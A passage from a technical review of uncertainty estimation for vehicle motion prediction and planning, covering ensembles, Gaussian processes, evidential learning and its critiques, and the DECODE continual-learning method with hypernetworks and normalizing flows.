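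They tested the method on nuScenes with ensembles of three, built from the published predictors LAformer, PGP and LaPred. The correlation between total uncertainty and minADE was 0.27 to 0.39 for deep ensembles, 0.21 to 0.37 for dropout and 0.15 to 0.27 for single models. Even at 0.39, uncertainty accounts for only about 15% of the variation in error. The ensembles also chose their final paths by a different rule from the single models, which may explain some of the difference between their correlations.

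In an ensemble with one copy of each predictor, error had a correlation of 0.36 with aleatoric uncertainty and 0.28 with epistemic uncertainty, which measures disagreement between the predictors. Combining the two raised the correlation only to 0.38. On ordinary recordings, large errors therefore seem to come more from scenes with several plausible futures than from scenes the training data did not cover.

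Epistemic uncertainty distinguished altered scenes from unaltered ones more clearly than aleatoric uncertainty did, though both rose. Distelzweig and colleagues reversed or shuffled the target vehicle's history, deleted three quarters of the lanes, or blanked out half of every vehicle's history. Except in the blanked-out scenes, the median epistemic uncertainty rose above the upper quartile for unaltered scenes. These alterations resemble sensor faults more than new cities or driving habits, so the result may not apply to those. The correlation between total uncertainty and error tended to fall in the altered scenes, where a reliable warning would be most useful.

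This pattern matches an earlier result from image analysis. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reports that epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose considerably on images very different from those in it, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

### Planning with an ensemble

The use of ensembles against distribution shift in driving goes back to Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*. Their method, robust imitative planning, chooses a path for the self-driving car itself instead of predicting the paths of others. Each member $k$ of the ensemble learns from expert driving and gives any candidate plan $y$ a log-likelihood $\log q_k(y\mid x)$, a measure of how plausibly an expert would have driven that way. The warning signal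 is the variance of this number across the members:

$$u(y)=\text{Var}_k\big[\log q_k(y\mid x)\big].$$

The ensemble also changes which plan the car follows. In the worst-case version, the planner rates each plan by its lowest log-likelihood under any member and picks the plan with the best such rating:

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_y\,\min_k\,\log q_k(y\mid x).$$

The averaged version uses the mean instead of the minimum. Both versions add a term that rewards ending near the destination. A hypothetical car that uses a three-member ensemble and encounters its first roundabout illustrates the difference.

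| Plan | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −2 | −15 | −6 | −15 | 40.7 |
| Around the circle | −6 | −8 | −7 | −7 | −8 | 0.7 |

A planner that relied on member 1 alone would drive across the island, and here the averaged version would too, by a narrow margin. The worst-case version follows the circle, but a single badly fitted member can make it reject a good plan. The averaged version also differs from the Bayesian average described earlier. It averages log-likelihoods, so one very low value counts heavily, whereas member 3's low likelihood would have little effect on an average of the likelihoods themselves.

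Filos and colleagues tested both versions in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. All planners learned from demonstrations in a single simulated town and then drove in situations that town did not contain, including roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles. They also drove through a busy town. A run counted as a success if the car reached its destination without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
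|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Ensemble, best case | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| Ensemble, averaged | 84% | 97.5% | 38% | 65% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87% | 87.5% | 42% | 63% |

The most informative comparison is with the best-case version, which also uses an ensemble but rates each plan by its most favourable member. It succeeded on only 6% of roundabout runs. The gains therefore come from counting the less favourable ratings too, not from the extra networks alone. The averaged and worst-case versions performed similarly. Each did better in one of the two scenarios, by two runs in one and four in the other, out of 50 roundabout runs and 40 hill runs.

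Even the best planner failed on more than half of the roundabout runs. Filos and colleagues concluded that caution is sometimes not enough, and built a version that asks a human driver to take over when the variance passes a threshold, then learns from what the driver does. Its success rate rose as it collected more demonstrations. The variance was also useful for predicting crashes a few seconds ahead. Malinin and colleagues later used the method as a baseline for *Shifts*.

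The variance has been a poor measure of prediction error. When Distelzweig and colleagues applied it to motion prediction, its correlation with minADE was only 0.04 to 0.17, which they attributed to the variance being a heuristic. The logarithm may be part of the problem. If two members give a path log-likelihoods of −100 and −120, the path is practically impossible under both, but the variance of the log-likelihoods is 100.

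Running an ensemble inside a planner is also slow. Filos and colleagues search for the best plan by gradient descent, which means evaluating every ensemble member at each step. Choosing from a fixed library of 64 plans was about twenty times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but was of little use in unfamiliar ones.

### Gaussian processes in a single pass

Much of the later work tries to get a similar signal from one network in a single pass. *probly* (2026), an overview of uncertainty methods in machine learning, gives the main reason as the computation required for many passes or full training runs. One family of methods makes only the network's last layer Bayesian.

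The spectral-normalized Gaussian process is an example that researchers have tried in motion prediction. Its encoder is built to resist the feature collapse that also threatens density models. Many image networks consist of residual layers, which output their input plus a learned correction, $h+c(h)$. Spectral normalisation limits how strongly a layer can stretch distances. If the correction can change by at most a fraction $L<1$ of the distance between two inputs, then

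$$\lVert (h_1+c(h_1))-(h_2+c(h_2))\rVert \geq (1-L)\,\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert,$$

so two different inputs cannot end up with the same output.

The last layer is a Gaussian process, which bases its confidence on the distance to the training scenes. It rates the similarity of two scenes as

$$k(h,h')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $\ell$ sets the scale. Scenes a distance $\ell$ apart have a similarity of 0.61, and at three times that distance it is only 0.01. Where similar training scenes exist, the variance of the output is low. Far from all of them, it returns to the value it had before any training.

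An exact Gaussian process would have to compare each new scene with every training scene. The approximation passes $h$ through a fixed set of random sinusoidal functions to get a vector $\psi(h)$. Inner products of these vectors approximate $k$. The last layer is then linear in $\psi(h)$, and its weights have a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. The variance of an output is $\psi(h)^{\top}\Sigma\,\psi(h)$, which can be computed in one pass.

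Schlauch, Wirth and Klein (2024), in *Informed Spectral Normalized Gaussian Processes for Trajectory Prediction*, added a spectral-normalized Gaussian process to CoverNet, a predictor that ranks a fixed set of candidate paths. Their version first learns which candidates stay on the road and then which ones drivers take. On a tenth of nuScenes, it trained in about 8 hours, compared with 6 for plain CoverNet and 120 for a version based on variational inference.

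When trained in Boston and tested in Singapore, the method cut the average error of the most likely path from 5.69 m to 4.82 m. The gain in the other direction was smaller, from 5.83 m to 5.36 m, and it disappeared when only the best of five paths counted. Schlauch and colleagues measured accuracy in a new city but did not check whether the variance rises there, so their results do not show that the method can detect unfamiliar scenes.

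The encoder's guarantee is also weaker than it looks. CoverNet's input is a top-down image of the scene, so spectral normalisation preserves distances between images. A driver going the wrong way may change far fewer pixels than a harmless difference in road layout.

A related method replaces the Gaussian process with a density model fitted to the features of a regularised network. This is close to what Wiederer and colleagues do with their Gaussian mixture. According to *probly*, the method detects unfamiliar data about as well as a deep ensemble.

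### Evidential predictors

Evidential learning instead trains the network to output its epistemic uncertainty directly. An ordinary predictor outputs one set of path probabilities. An evidential one outputs a distribution over such sets, usually a Dirichlet distribution with one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per path. The expected probability of path $k$ is

$$\bar p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_j\alpha_j,$$

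and the total $\alpha_0$ plays the role of evidence. For a T-junction, parameters of (1, 1) and (50, 50) both give each turn a probability of 0.5. With (1, 1), every split between left and right is equally plausible. With (50, 50), the probability of a left turn is 0.5 give or take 0.05, about as if the predictor had watched a hundred cars. The softmax cannot express this difference.

Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, compute the evidence from a density model. They too start from CoverNet, with 64 candidate paths, and set

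$$\alpha_c = 1 + N_c\, r(z\mid c).$$

Here $N_c$ is the number of training scenes in which candidate $c$ was the closest to the true path, and $r(z\mid c)$ is a normalizing flow's estimate of the density of the current scene's features $z$ among those scenes. If $N_c$ is 1,000 and the density is 0.2, the scene adds 200 to $\alpha_c$. In an unfamiliar scene the density should be near zero, so every $\alpha_c$ approaches 1 and their total approaches 64, its value when there is no evidence.

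The method computes the evidence separately for the vehicle's own past, the map and the surrounding traffic, then averages the three. Extra decoders reconstruct each of these inputs, which makes the encoder less likely to discard details. Keeping the evidence separate also makes a warning easier to interpret. In one test scene, a car drove through ordinary heavy traffic, but faster than any car in the training data. The evidence from its own movement fell to almost zero, while the evidence from the traffic stayed high.

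Itkina and Kochenderfer first tested detection by training on slow vehicles and treating fast ones as unfamiliar. Their method reached an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.913 for an ensemble of ten and 0.693 for an ensemble of five. Using plain CoverNet's top path probability to detect the fast cars gave only 0.241, far worse than guessing, because the network was usually more confident about them. They then trained on Singapore scenes without roundabouts and tested on Boston scenes with them. Their method scored 0.838, and the ensemble of ten scored 0.553.

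The second comparison probably makes ensembles look weaker than they are. The ensemble's score was the variance of a single number, the probability of the predicted path. On the same scenes, the ensemble's averaged top probability reached 0.777, even though it ignores disagreement. Itkina and Kochenderfer's method also predicts somewhat worse. With slow traffic, its most likely path had an error of 4.71 m, compared with 4.33 m for plain CoverNet and 4.25 m for the ensemble of ten. They also note that the flows are slow to train and scale poorly to long feature lists. They used four numbers per input, whereas DECODE's features have 256.

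Marvi, Rist and colleagues (2025), in *Evidential Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-Modal Trajectory Prediction*, extend the idea to positions. For each coordinate at each time step, their network outputs a predicted value $\gamma$ and three further numbers, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These define a distribution over the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and give

$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

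The number $\nu$ acts like a count of observations. If the aleatoric variance is 2 m², a $\nu$ of 20 gives an epistemic variance of 0.1 m², and a $\nu$ of 0.5 gives 4 m².

One prediction takes 5.6 milliseconds, almost nine times faster than ensembles or dropout in the same tests, which implies that those take about 50 milliseconds. A car that updates its tracks ten times a second could run any of these methods within its 100-millisecond cycle, but ensembles or dropout would use about half of it.

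Marvi and colleagues evaluated the uncertainty estimates by discarding the most uncertain predictions step by step and plotting the error that remained, so a smaller area under the curve is better. On Argoverse 2, the area was 0.32 for their method, 0.34 for a deep ensemble and 0.37 for the plain predictor. But the area also shrinks when a predictor is more accurate, and their method had a minADE of 0.83 m, compared with 0.91 m for the ensemble and 1.06 m for the plain predictor. Dividing each area by the corresponding minADE gives 0.39, 0.37 and 0.35, so the advantage seems to come from accuracy and not from a better ranking of predictions by uncertainty.

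The uncertainty scores were more useful for choosing training data. When a model trained on half of Argoverse 2 was given another quarter of the data, its minADE was 0.85 m if the quarter was random and 0.81 m if it was the quarter with the highest predicted uncertainty. The second result was slightly better than training on all the data. The scores therefore contain useful information, but they combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so this does not show that the epistemic part measures a lack of data.

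### What determines the evidence

Researchers have long disputed whether evidence measures a lack of data at all. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2022 that under evidential training, epistemic uncertainty does not vanish even with infinite data. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in those proofs but reached a sharper version of the conclusion.

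Their argument concerns a family of losses that reward the right answer but also pull the Dirichlet distribution towards a flat one, with a strength $\lambda$. Shen and colleagues show that several of these losses amount to the same instruction. For a scene with observed outcome $k$, the network should match a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are all 1, except that $\alpha_k$ is larger by $1/\lambda$. The outcome varies between similar scenes, so the network has to settle on a compromise. Since the logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters, the best compromise is simply the Dirichlet distribution with the average parameters:

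$$\alpha_k = 1+\frac{\eta_k}{\lambda},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the true probability of outcome $k$.

In familiar scenes, the developer's choice of $\lambda$ sets the amount of evidence, because the number of training scenes does not appear in this formula. At a T-junction where half the drivers turn each way, $\lambda=0.01$ gives a target of (51, 51), whether the training data contain a hundred such junctions or a million. Changing $\lambda$ to 0.1 makes the target (6, 6). By contrast, Bayesian counting from a prior of (1, 1) would give (6, 6) after ten cars and (501, 501) after a thousand.

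Shen and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers supported this. As they enlarged the training set, accuracy rose but epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. The methods they tested included Posterior Networks, which Itkina and Kochenderfer build on, and Natural Posterior Networks, which DECODE draws on.

For predicted positions, the problem appears as an ambiguity, because the part of Marvi and colleagues' loss that fits the data depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha=2$, the values $\nu=1$ and $\beta=1$ fit any set of recordings exactly as well as $\nu=0.1$ and $\beta=0.18$. The total variance is 2 m² in both cases, but the epistemic share is half with the first pair and 91% with the second. The recordings cannot show which split is right, so penalty terms in the loss determine the split. One of these terms lowers $\nu$ where errors are large,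 so the evidence reflects how hard a scene is to predict as well as how rare it is. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, discuss such identifiability problems for classification, regression and counts, and describe the resulting epistemic uncertainty as relative rather than absolute.

Evidential methods could still work as detectors. Shen and colleagues see them as a kind of out-of-distribution detector, since training raises the evidence on familiar inputs and it may stay lower elsewhere. In their tests, detection improved as $\lambda$ shrank, which makes sense if only the gap in evidence between familiar and unfamiliar inputs matters. Relative evidence is enough to rank scenes by how unfamiliar they are, but it is a weaker basis for weighting one model's prediction against another's, because two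 models trained with different values of $\lambda$ would produce different evidence from the same data.

Some researchers defend the methods on these modest terms. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a study of how people click on search results, accepts that minimising an evidential loss can collapse the distribution to a single point, which is also what the formula above gives as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The paper still uses evidential learning as a heuristic, but adds a term that rewards spread and stops training early to prevent the collapse. By contrast, *Can we trust our models?* (2026) describes evidential learning as unsuitable for proper epistemic uncertainty, and proposes a way to test whether a classifier's uncertainty estimates can be trusted.

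Other papers try to fix how evidential networks are trained. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) examines a fault in standard evidential losses. They give almost no learning signal for training examples whose evidence is near zero, so the network can stop learning from the examples least familiar to it. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) replaces the training objective with one based on possibility theory, an alternative to probability theory.

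Ensembles are not a perfect standard either. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as a model sees more data, but ordinary ensembles do not reliably show this behaviour. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) tests deep ensembles, dropout and evidential learning against this principle, and proposes a modified loss to restore the behaviour in ensembles.

Shen and colleagues attribute the fault in evidential learning to its use of a single network, because one set of weights doesn't show what other networks would have predicted. They instead train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of those networks' predictions. On image data, this distilled network was among the best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its epistemic uncertainty did fall as the training set grew. Developers still have to train several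 networks, but the car needs only one forward pass per prediction. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest distillation for motion predictors for the same reason.

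## Training specialised models and choosing one by likelihood

DECODE, which Li and colleagues first posted in 2024 and published in a journal in 2026, needs a specialised model for each kind of traffic before it can choose between them. Further training on each new dataset, the obvious way to get these models, has a serious drawback.

### How retraining erases earlier skills

A developer with recordings from a new kind of road can retrain the predictor on all the data collected so far, but this takes more compute each time the collection grows. Training on only the new recordings takes less compute, but it changes the weights used to predict the old scenes, and nothing in the loss keeps those predictions accurate. Researchers call the resulting drop in accuracy catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the study of how to avoid it.

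Training a predictor on new road types can greatly reduce its accuracy on earlier ones. Li and colleagues trained an established predictor, Motion Transformer, on German roundabouts and then on motorways, which raised its minADE on roundabouts from 0.47 m to 9.01 m. Training it next on urban junctions lowered the roundabout error to 2.49 m, presumably because cars turn at junctions much as they do at roundabouts. But the motorway error rose from 0.44 m to 23.5 m, more than twice the error that Ettinger and colleagues got on Waymo by assuming that each car keeps its current velocity.

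Most remedies for forgetting in motion prediction keep some of the old data. *H2C* (2025), for example, stores a small selection of earlier scenes and replays them while the predictor learns new ones. On INTERACTION, a dataset of varied traffic scenes, this reduced forgetting by 22.71% on average. Li and colleagues object that representative scenes are hard to choose and that the store keeps growing. Some researchers replay synthetic scenes instead, but this requires a generator that can produce realistic traffic with varying numbers of road users on complicated roads.

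Parameter isolation gives each domain its own weights and keeps the old ones unchanged. This prevents forgetting, but storage grows with each domain. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no motion predictor that used parameter isolation. However, the first version of DECODE, from November 2024, had already combined it with a penalty on changes to old weights.

### Generating weights from a short query

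DECODE's general model is a Motion Transformer with six encoder layers and six decoder layers, trained on 487,000 Waymo scenes. Li and colleagues freeze the encoder and decoder and add one layer to the end of the decoder. Only this layer differs between domains. Freezing the encoder also keeps the features stable for the normalizing flows, the density models that score them. If later training changed the features, a flow fitted to the old roundabout features would no longer match the new ones.

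The added layer does not store its own weights. A second network, called a hypernetwork, outputs them. Its input is a domain query, a list of 128 numbers that stands for one domain, and from the same query it also generates the weights of that domain's flow:

$$\theta^{(m)}=\mathcal{H}_\theta(q^{(m)};\Theta_\theta),\qquad \omega^{(m)}=\mathcal{H}_\omega(q^{(m)};\Theta_\omega).$$

Here $q^{(m)}$ is the query for domain $m$, $\theta^{(m)}$ are the weights of its decoder layer and $\omega^{(m)}$ are those of its flow. The hypernetwork's own parameters, $\Theta_\theta$ and $\Theta_\omega$ (together $\Theta$), are shared by all domains. Each new domain therefore adds 128 stored numbers instead of a full decoder layer and flow, although the hypernetwork's parameters must also be stored from the start.

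The method comes from *Continual learning with hypernetworks* (von Oswald, Henning and colleagues, 2019), which used it for image classification. A decoder layer has far too many weights for a small network to output at once, so DECODE also follows the paper in running the hypernetwork many times. Each run outputs one block of weights, and a second list of 128 numbers indicates which block. In DECODE, the blocks range from 1,280 weights for a coupling layer of the flow to 16,384 for the part of the decoder that attends to other road users.

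Hypernetworks are hard to train because a small change in their parameters can alter many generated weights at once. Li and colleagues therefore rescale every query to length one and choose the hypernetwork's initial parameters so that the weights it generates start at a reasonable size.

### Learning a domain without changing the others

DECODE adds a domain when new data arrive and the general model does poorly on them. Training then adjusts the hypernetwork and the new query to minimise a loss with three parts:

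$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{motion}}+L_{\text{domain}}+L_{\text{reg}}.$$

$L_{\text{motion}}$ is low when the decoder gives the true paths in the new domain a high probability. $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the negative log-likelihood that fits the flow. The third part penalises changes to the weights generated for earlier domains:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left\lVert \mathcal{H}(q^{(i)};\Theta^{*})-\mathcal{H}(q^{(i)};\Theta+\Delta\Theta)\right\rVert^{2}.$$

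$\Theta^{*}$ is a copy of the hypernetwork's parameters from before training on the new domain, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\Delta\Theta$ is the change that the other losses would make in the next step, so the penalty applies to the parameters as they would be after that step. Von Oswald and colleagues found that this look-ahead improved results only slightly. The penalty requires the old queries and $\Theta^{*}$ but no old scenes.

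A hypernetwork that outputs a single decoder weight, $\theta=\Theta_1q_1+\Theta_2q_2$, can illustrate the effect. Suppose that after training on roundabouts, $\Theta=(3,1)$ and the roundabout query is $(1,0)$, so the weight is 3. The motorway query is $(0.6,0.8)$, and motorways need a weight of 5.

| Hypernetwork parameters | Motorway weight | Roundabout weight | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), before the change | 2.6 | 3 | 0 |
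| (7, 1) | 5 | 7 | 16λ |
| (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Changing the parameters to (7, 1) or (3, 4) would work equally well for motorways, but the penalty steers training towards (3, 4) because it leaves the roundabout weight unchanged. If both domains had the query $(1,0)$, any change to the motorway weight would also change the roundabout weight. Training can avoid this by adjusting the new domain's query too, but the hypernetwork has a fixed size, and each added domain further limits how its parameters can change.

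The number of domains a hypernetwork can hold depends on the task. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one on 100 digit-recognition tasks in a row, each with the pixels scrambled differently, and accuracy on the early tasks barely fell. Their networks were much simpler than a transformer decoder, and Li and colleagues tested only three driving domains.

The penalty is also an indirect measure of forgetting. It penalises changes to all generated weights equally, although some weights affect the predicted paths much more than others. It also discourages changes to old weights without preventing them, so training can still change them somewhat to fit the new domain better.

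### Choosing a decoder for each scene

On the road, DECODE has to infer the domain of each scene. The encoder computes the features $h$, every domain's flow calculates their density, and DECODE uses the decoder layer that belongs to the flow with the highest value:

$$m^{*}=\underset{m}{\arg\max}\;p_h(h;\omega^{(m)}).$$

If all the densities are low, the general model has more influence on the prediction.

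This rule has a simple justification in Bayesian terms. If $\pi_m$ is the share of domain $m$ in the car's driving, the probability that a scene belongs to it is

$$P(m\mid h)=\frac{\pi_m\,p_h(h;\omega^{(m)})}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p_h(h;\omega^{(j)})}.$$

When the domains have equal shares, the one with the highest density is also the most probable. Suppose the flows for roundabouts, junctions and motorways give a scene log-densities of −310, −335 and −420. DECODE picks the roundabout decoder, and the formula makes roundabouts $e^{25}$ times more probable than junctions. Even if the car met a thousand junctions for every roundabout, the log-ratio would fall by only 6.9, so the shares matter only when the log-densities are close. However, the large ratio does not guarantee a correct choice, because it depends on both flows' densities being accurate.

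A simpler method would run every decoder and keep the most confident prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this idea on five classification tasks, each with a different pair of digits to distinguish. Accuracy was 99.79% when they supplied the task for each image, but fell to 69.48% when they used the task weights that gave the most confident prediction. On ten tasks with differently scrambled pixels, which are much easier to tell apart, accuracy fell only from 97.57% to 91.75%.

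*Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions* (2023) argues that the usual training loss tends to make networks highly confident even on unfamiliar inputs. A decoder trained on motorways could likewise be certain about a roundabout. To counter this, the paper averages each model's predictions over several altered copies of the image, because the predictions should vary more when the image is unfamiliar to the model. DECODE avoids the problem by comparing densities, which do not depend on the decoders' confidence.

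There is a theoretical reason to base the choice on familiarity. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) considers classifiers that learn new classes in stages and must work out which stage an image belongs to. The probability of a class is then a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{task }k,\text{ class }j\mid x)=P(\text{class }j\mid x,\text{ task }k)\;P(\text{task }k\mid x).$$

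The paper proves that the quality of the task choice and the quality of out-of-distribution detection bound each other, so a system can't do well at one and badly at the other. In classification, picking the wrong task always gives a wrong answer, because each task has its own classes, but in motion prediction the wrong decoder may still predict a nearly correct path.

Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction*, argue that a separate familiarity detector for each task is not the best choice, because it ignores what the system knows about the other tasks. They use a likelihood ratio instead. DECODE's comparison between flows is partly similar to this ratio.

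All of this concerns which domain a scene comes from, but the car needs the decoder that will predict best. Prediction errors can't be measured until the other cars have moved, so Li and colleagues assume that the more familiar a scene is to a specialised model, the better the model's predictions will be. This is plausible when the domains are as different as a roundabout and a motorway, but less obviously right for scenes that occur in both domains.

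Differences in the amount of training data can also mean that the decoder for the most familiar domain is not the most accurate. A flow's density integrates to one regardless of the number of scenes it was fitted to, so it gives the share of a domain's scenes that lie near $h$, not their number. In Li and colleagues' test, the roundabout dataset has 76,112 training scenes and the junction dataset has 8,056. If a scene's density is three times higher under the junction flow, DECODE uses the junction decoder, although the roundabout decoder has trained on about three times as many nearby scenes. The roundabout decoder might then predict better, unless drivers behave differently at the two kinds of site. Itkina and Kochenderfer's evidence formula accounts for dataset size by multiplying each density by the number of training scenes.

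### Roundabouts, motorways and junctions in sequence

Li and colleagues tested DECODE on three datasets recorded by drones in Germany, rounD (roundabouts), highD (motorways) and inD (urban junctions). They trained it on the datasets in that order, without access to earlier training scenes. The system used one second of movement to predict the next six.

| Dataset | Domain | Training scenes | Test scenes |
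|---|---|---|---|
| rounD | Roundabouts | 76,112 | 12,416 |
| highD | Motorways | 91,160 | 28,032 |
| inD | Urban junctions | 8,056 | 2,280 |

After each phase, they measured the error on every domain learned so far. Write $R_{i,j}$ for the minADE on domain $i$ after phase $j$. Three phases give six such values. The average error is their mean, and the forgetting rate is the mean rise in error since the phase in which the system learned the domain:

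$$\text{average error}=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i\le j}R_{i,j},\qquad \text{forgetting}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i<j}\left(R_{i,j}-R_{i,i}\right).$$

The table gives the minADE in metres after each successive training phase, for DECODE and four alternatives that use the same predictor. DECODE's error on roundabouts rose by 0.002 m after training on motorways and by 0.055 m after training on junctions. Its error on motorways rose by 0.075 m after training on junctions, and the mean of the three rises was 0.044 m. Elastic weight consolidation estimates which weights mattered most for earlier data and penalises changes to them.

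| Method | Roundabouts | Motorways | Junctions | Average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model, unchanged | 0.938, 0.938, 0.938 | 0.906, 0.906 | 1.127 | 0.959 | 0 |
| Retrained without protection | 0.470, 9.008, 2.487 | 0.442, 23.505 | 0.758 | 6.11 | 11.21 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.520, 2.345, 1.819 | 0.364, 6.429 | 0.755 | 2.04 | 3.06 |
| Replay of stored scenes | 0.470, 1.680, 1.313 | 0.443, 0.778 | 0.712 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
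| DECODE | 0.523, 0.525, 0.578 | 0.520, 0.595 | 0.765 | 0.584 | 0.044 |

DECODE improves on the general model in every domain and phase, and its average error is 39% lower. This is good evidence that specialising is worthwhile here, and that DECODE keeps most of the benefit as it learns more domains.

DECODE learns each new domain slightly less well than ordinary retraining does. After the first phase, the predictor trained only on roundabouts had an error of 0.470 m there, compared with 0.523 m for DECODE. The gap was larger on motorways, at 0.442 m compared with 0.520 m. This is probably because DECODE can adapt only one decoder layer, and only through the hypernetwork. Ordinary retraining would be better for a developer who has a single domain and no plans to add others.

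The average of 0.584 m also gives the domains unequal weight. Three of the six values are for roundabouts and only one is for junctions, where every method in the table had its highest initial error. After the last phase, DECODE's mean error over the three domains was 0.646 m, compared with 0.990 m for the general model. The journal version adds newer methods, one of which, DER++, did marginally better on this measure, with 0.639 m. DER++ replays old examples together with the model's earlier outputs for them, so it has to store data that DECODE can discard.

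DECODE has a low forgetting rate, but the rate for DualPrompt, which keeps a pool of small learned inputs and selects among them for each scene, is slightly lower, at 0.040 on minADE. The difference is too small to matter much, and forgetting is only informative alongside accuracy. For example, the general model has a forgetting rate of exactly zero because it never changes, but its error is much higher.

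The flows separated the three domains with an AUROC of 0.988, which is strong evidence that DECODE can match a model to scenes from these domains, as Li and colleagues argue. But the domains are easy to tell apart, because motorway traffic is fast and nearly straight and a roundabout is obvious from the map. A simple rule based on speed and lane shape might do almost as well. The AUROC is also little evidence of how well the flows would handle scenes from outside all three datasets, or domains that share the same roads.

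The cause of DECODE's forgetting is harder to identify. Adding a domain can change the weights generated for earlier domains, and it also adds a flow that may give some of their scenes a higher likelihood than the correct flow does. Between the second and third phases, the roundabout error rose by 0.053 m. If DECODE sent 2% of roundabout scenes to the wrong decoder, those scenes would need an average extra error of about 2.7 m to account for the whole rise. That is possible, but changes in the weights probably contributed too.

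### The effect of the training order

Li and colleagues report one order, which starts with the largest contrast, from roundabouts to motorways. Evidence from driving planners suggests that a different order could change how the methods compare. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained two planners on seven groups of scenes from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. They compared four ways of updating the planners and scored the results on recorded paths and in simulation.

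Repeating the training with a different random seed barely changed the final ranking of the four methods, with a rank correlation of 0.95 for one planner and 0.84 for the other. Reversing the order of the groups lowered the correlations to 0.41 and −0.03.

Much of this comes from one group of scenes, those labelled "stationary". Training on them severely reduced one planner's performance on the other groups unless it used replay or a similar safeguard. When this group came last, the planner scored 0.51 higher with replay than without protection, on a driving score from 0 to 1. In the reverse order, later training repaired the damage and the gap was only 0.01. In DECODE's test, training on motorways similarly raised the unprotected predictor's error on roundabouts, and training on junctions then undid most of the increase. If motorways had come last, the unprotected predictor would have looked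 worse on roundabouts and better on motorways in the final comparison.

DECODE may be less sensitive to training order, because each domain has its own generated weights. Freezing most of the network would not be enough. In *ContinualDrive*, one method trained only small added modules on a frozen planner, but all groups shared those modules, and training on the "stationary" group harmed performance on the other groups about twice as much as when the whole network was trainable. Order could still affect DECODE through its penalty, which leaves the first domain unconstrained and restricts every later one. Junctions came last, with the least data and the most constraints, so their error of 0.765 m may be due as much to the set-up as to the junctions themselves.

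In half of the twelve runs with one planner, the final version predicted the recorded paths better than the original, but in all twelve it drove worse in simulation. This result does not apply directly to DECODE, which predicts the motion of other road users instead of controlling the car, but a lower minADE alone does not show that a car using DECODE would drive better.

### When domains resemble each other

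Li and colleagues also tested DECODE on image classification, where the tasks are harder to tell apart. They replaced the motion predictor with a frozen image network and trained the system on two sequences of tasks. One used five very different datasets, including handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and photographs. The other split CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of a hundred kinds of object, into ten tasks of ten classes each. Accuracy is given as a percentage and forgetting in percentage points. CODA-Prompt is another method that selects among learned inputs.

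| Method | Five datasets: accuracy | Forgetting | CIFAR-100: accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE | 90.56 | 0.05 | 86.41 | 4.55 |
| DualPrompt | 88.08 | 2.21 | 86.51 | 5.16 |
| CODA-Prompt | 84.82 | 13.24 | 91.71 | 3.26 |

DECODE was the best method on the five datasets and showed almost no forgetting. On CIFAR-100, it scored about the same as DualPrompt and more than five points below CODA-Prompt. Li and colleagues observe that the flow works better when the tasks are diverse.

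The hypernetwork must have preserved the old weights well on the five datasets, or accuracy would have fallen. The larger drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 therefore probably comes mainly from the flows selecting the wrong task, although preserving the weights is also harder for ten tasks than for five.

Many of the domains that matter in driving are closer to CIFAR-100 than to the three German datasets. Li and colleagues list weather, daily routines and local social norms as possible differences between domains. Two cities may have nearly identical roundabouts but different habits about who yields. If the features barely differ, selecting a model by the flows' likelihoods will often give the one for the wrong city. The mistake would be harmless where drivers in both cities behave alike, but it would matter when one car has to yield, which is also when a specialised model should be most useful.

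### The cost of each added domain

A larger set of specialised models also takes longer to search. Li and colleagues measured the time per frame on roundabout scenes with up to eight target vehicles. DECODE began at about the same speed as the other methods, but its computing time grew faster than theirs, increasing linearly with the number of domains. However many domains there are, the encoder runs once and only one specialised decoder layer has to run, but every flow has to score the scene. Three domains are manageable, but a system with a separate model for each city, road type and kind of weather could need hundreds of flows.

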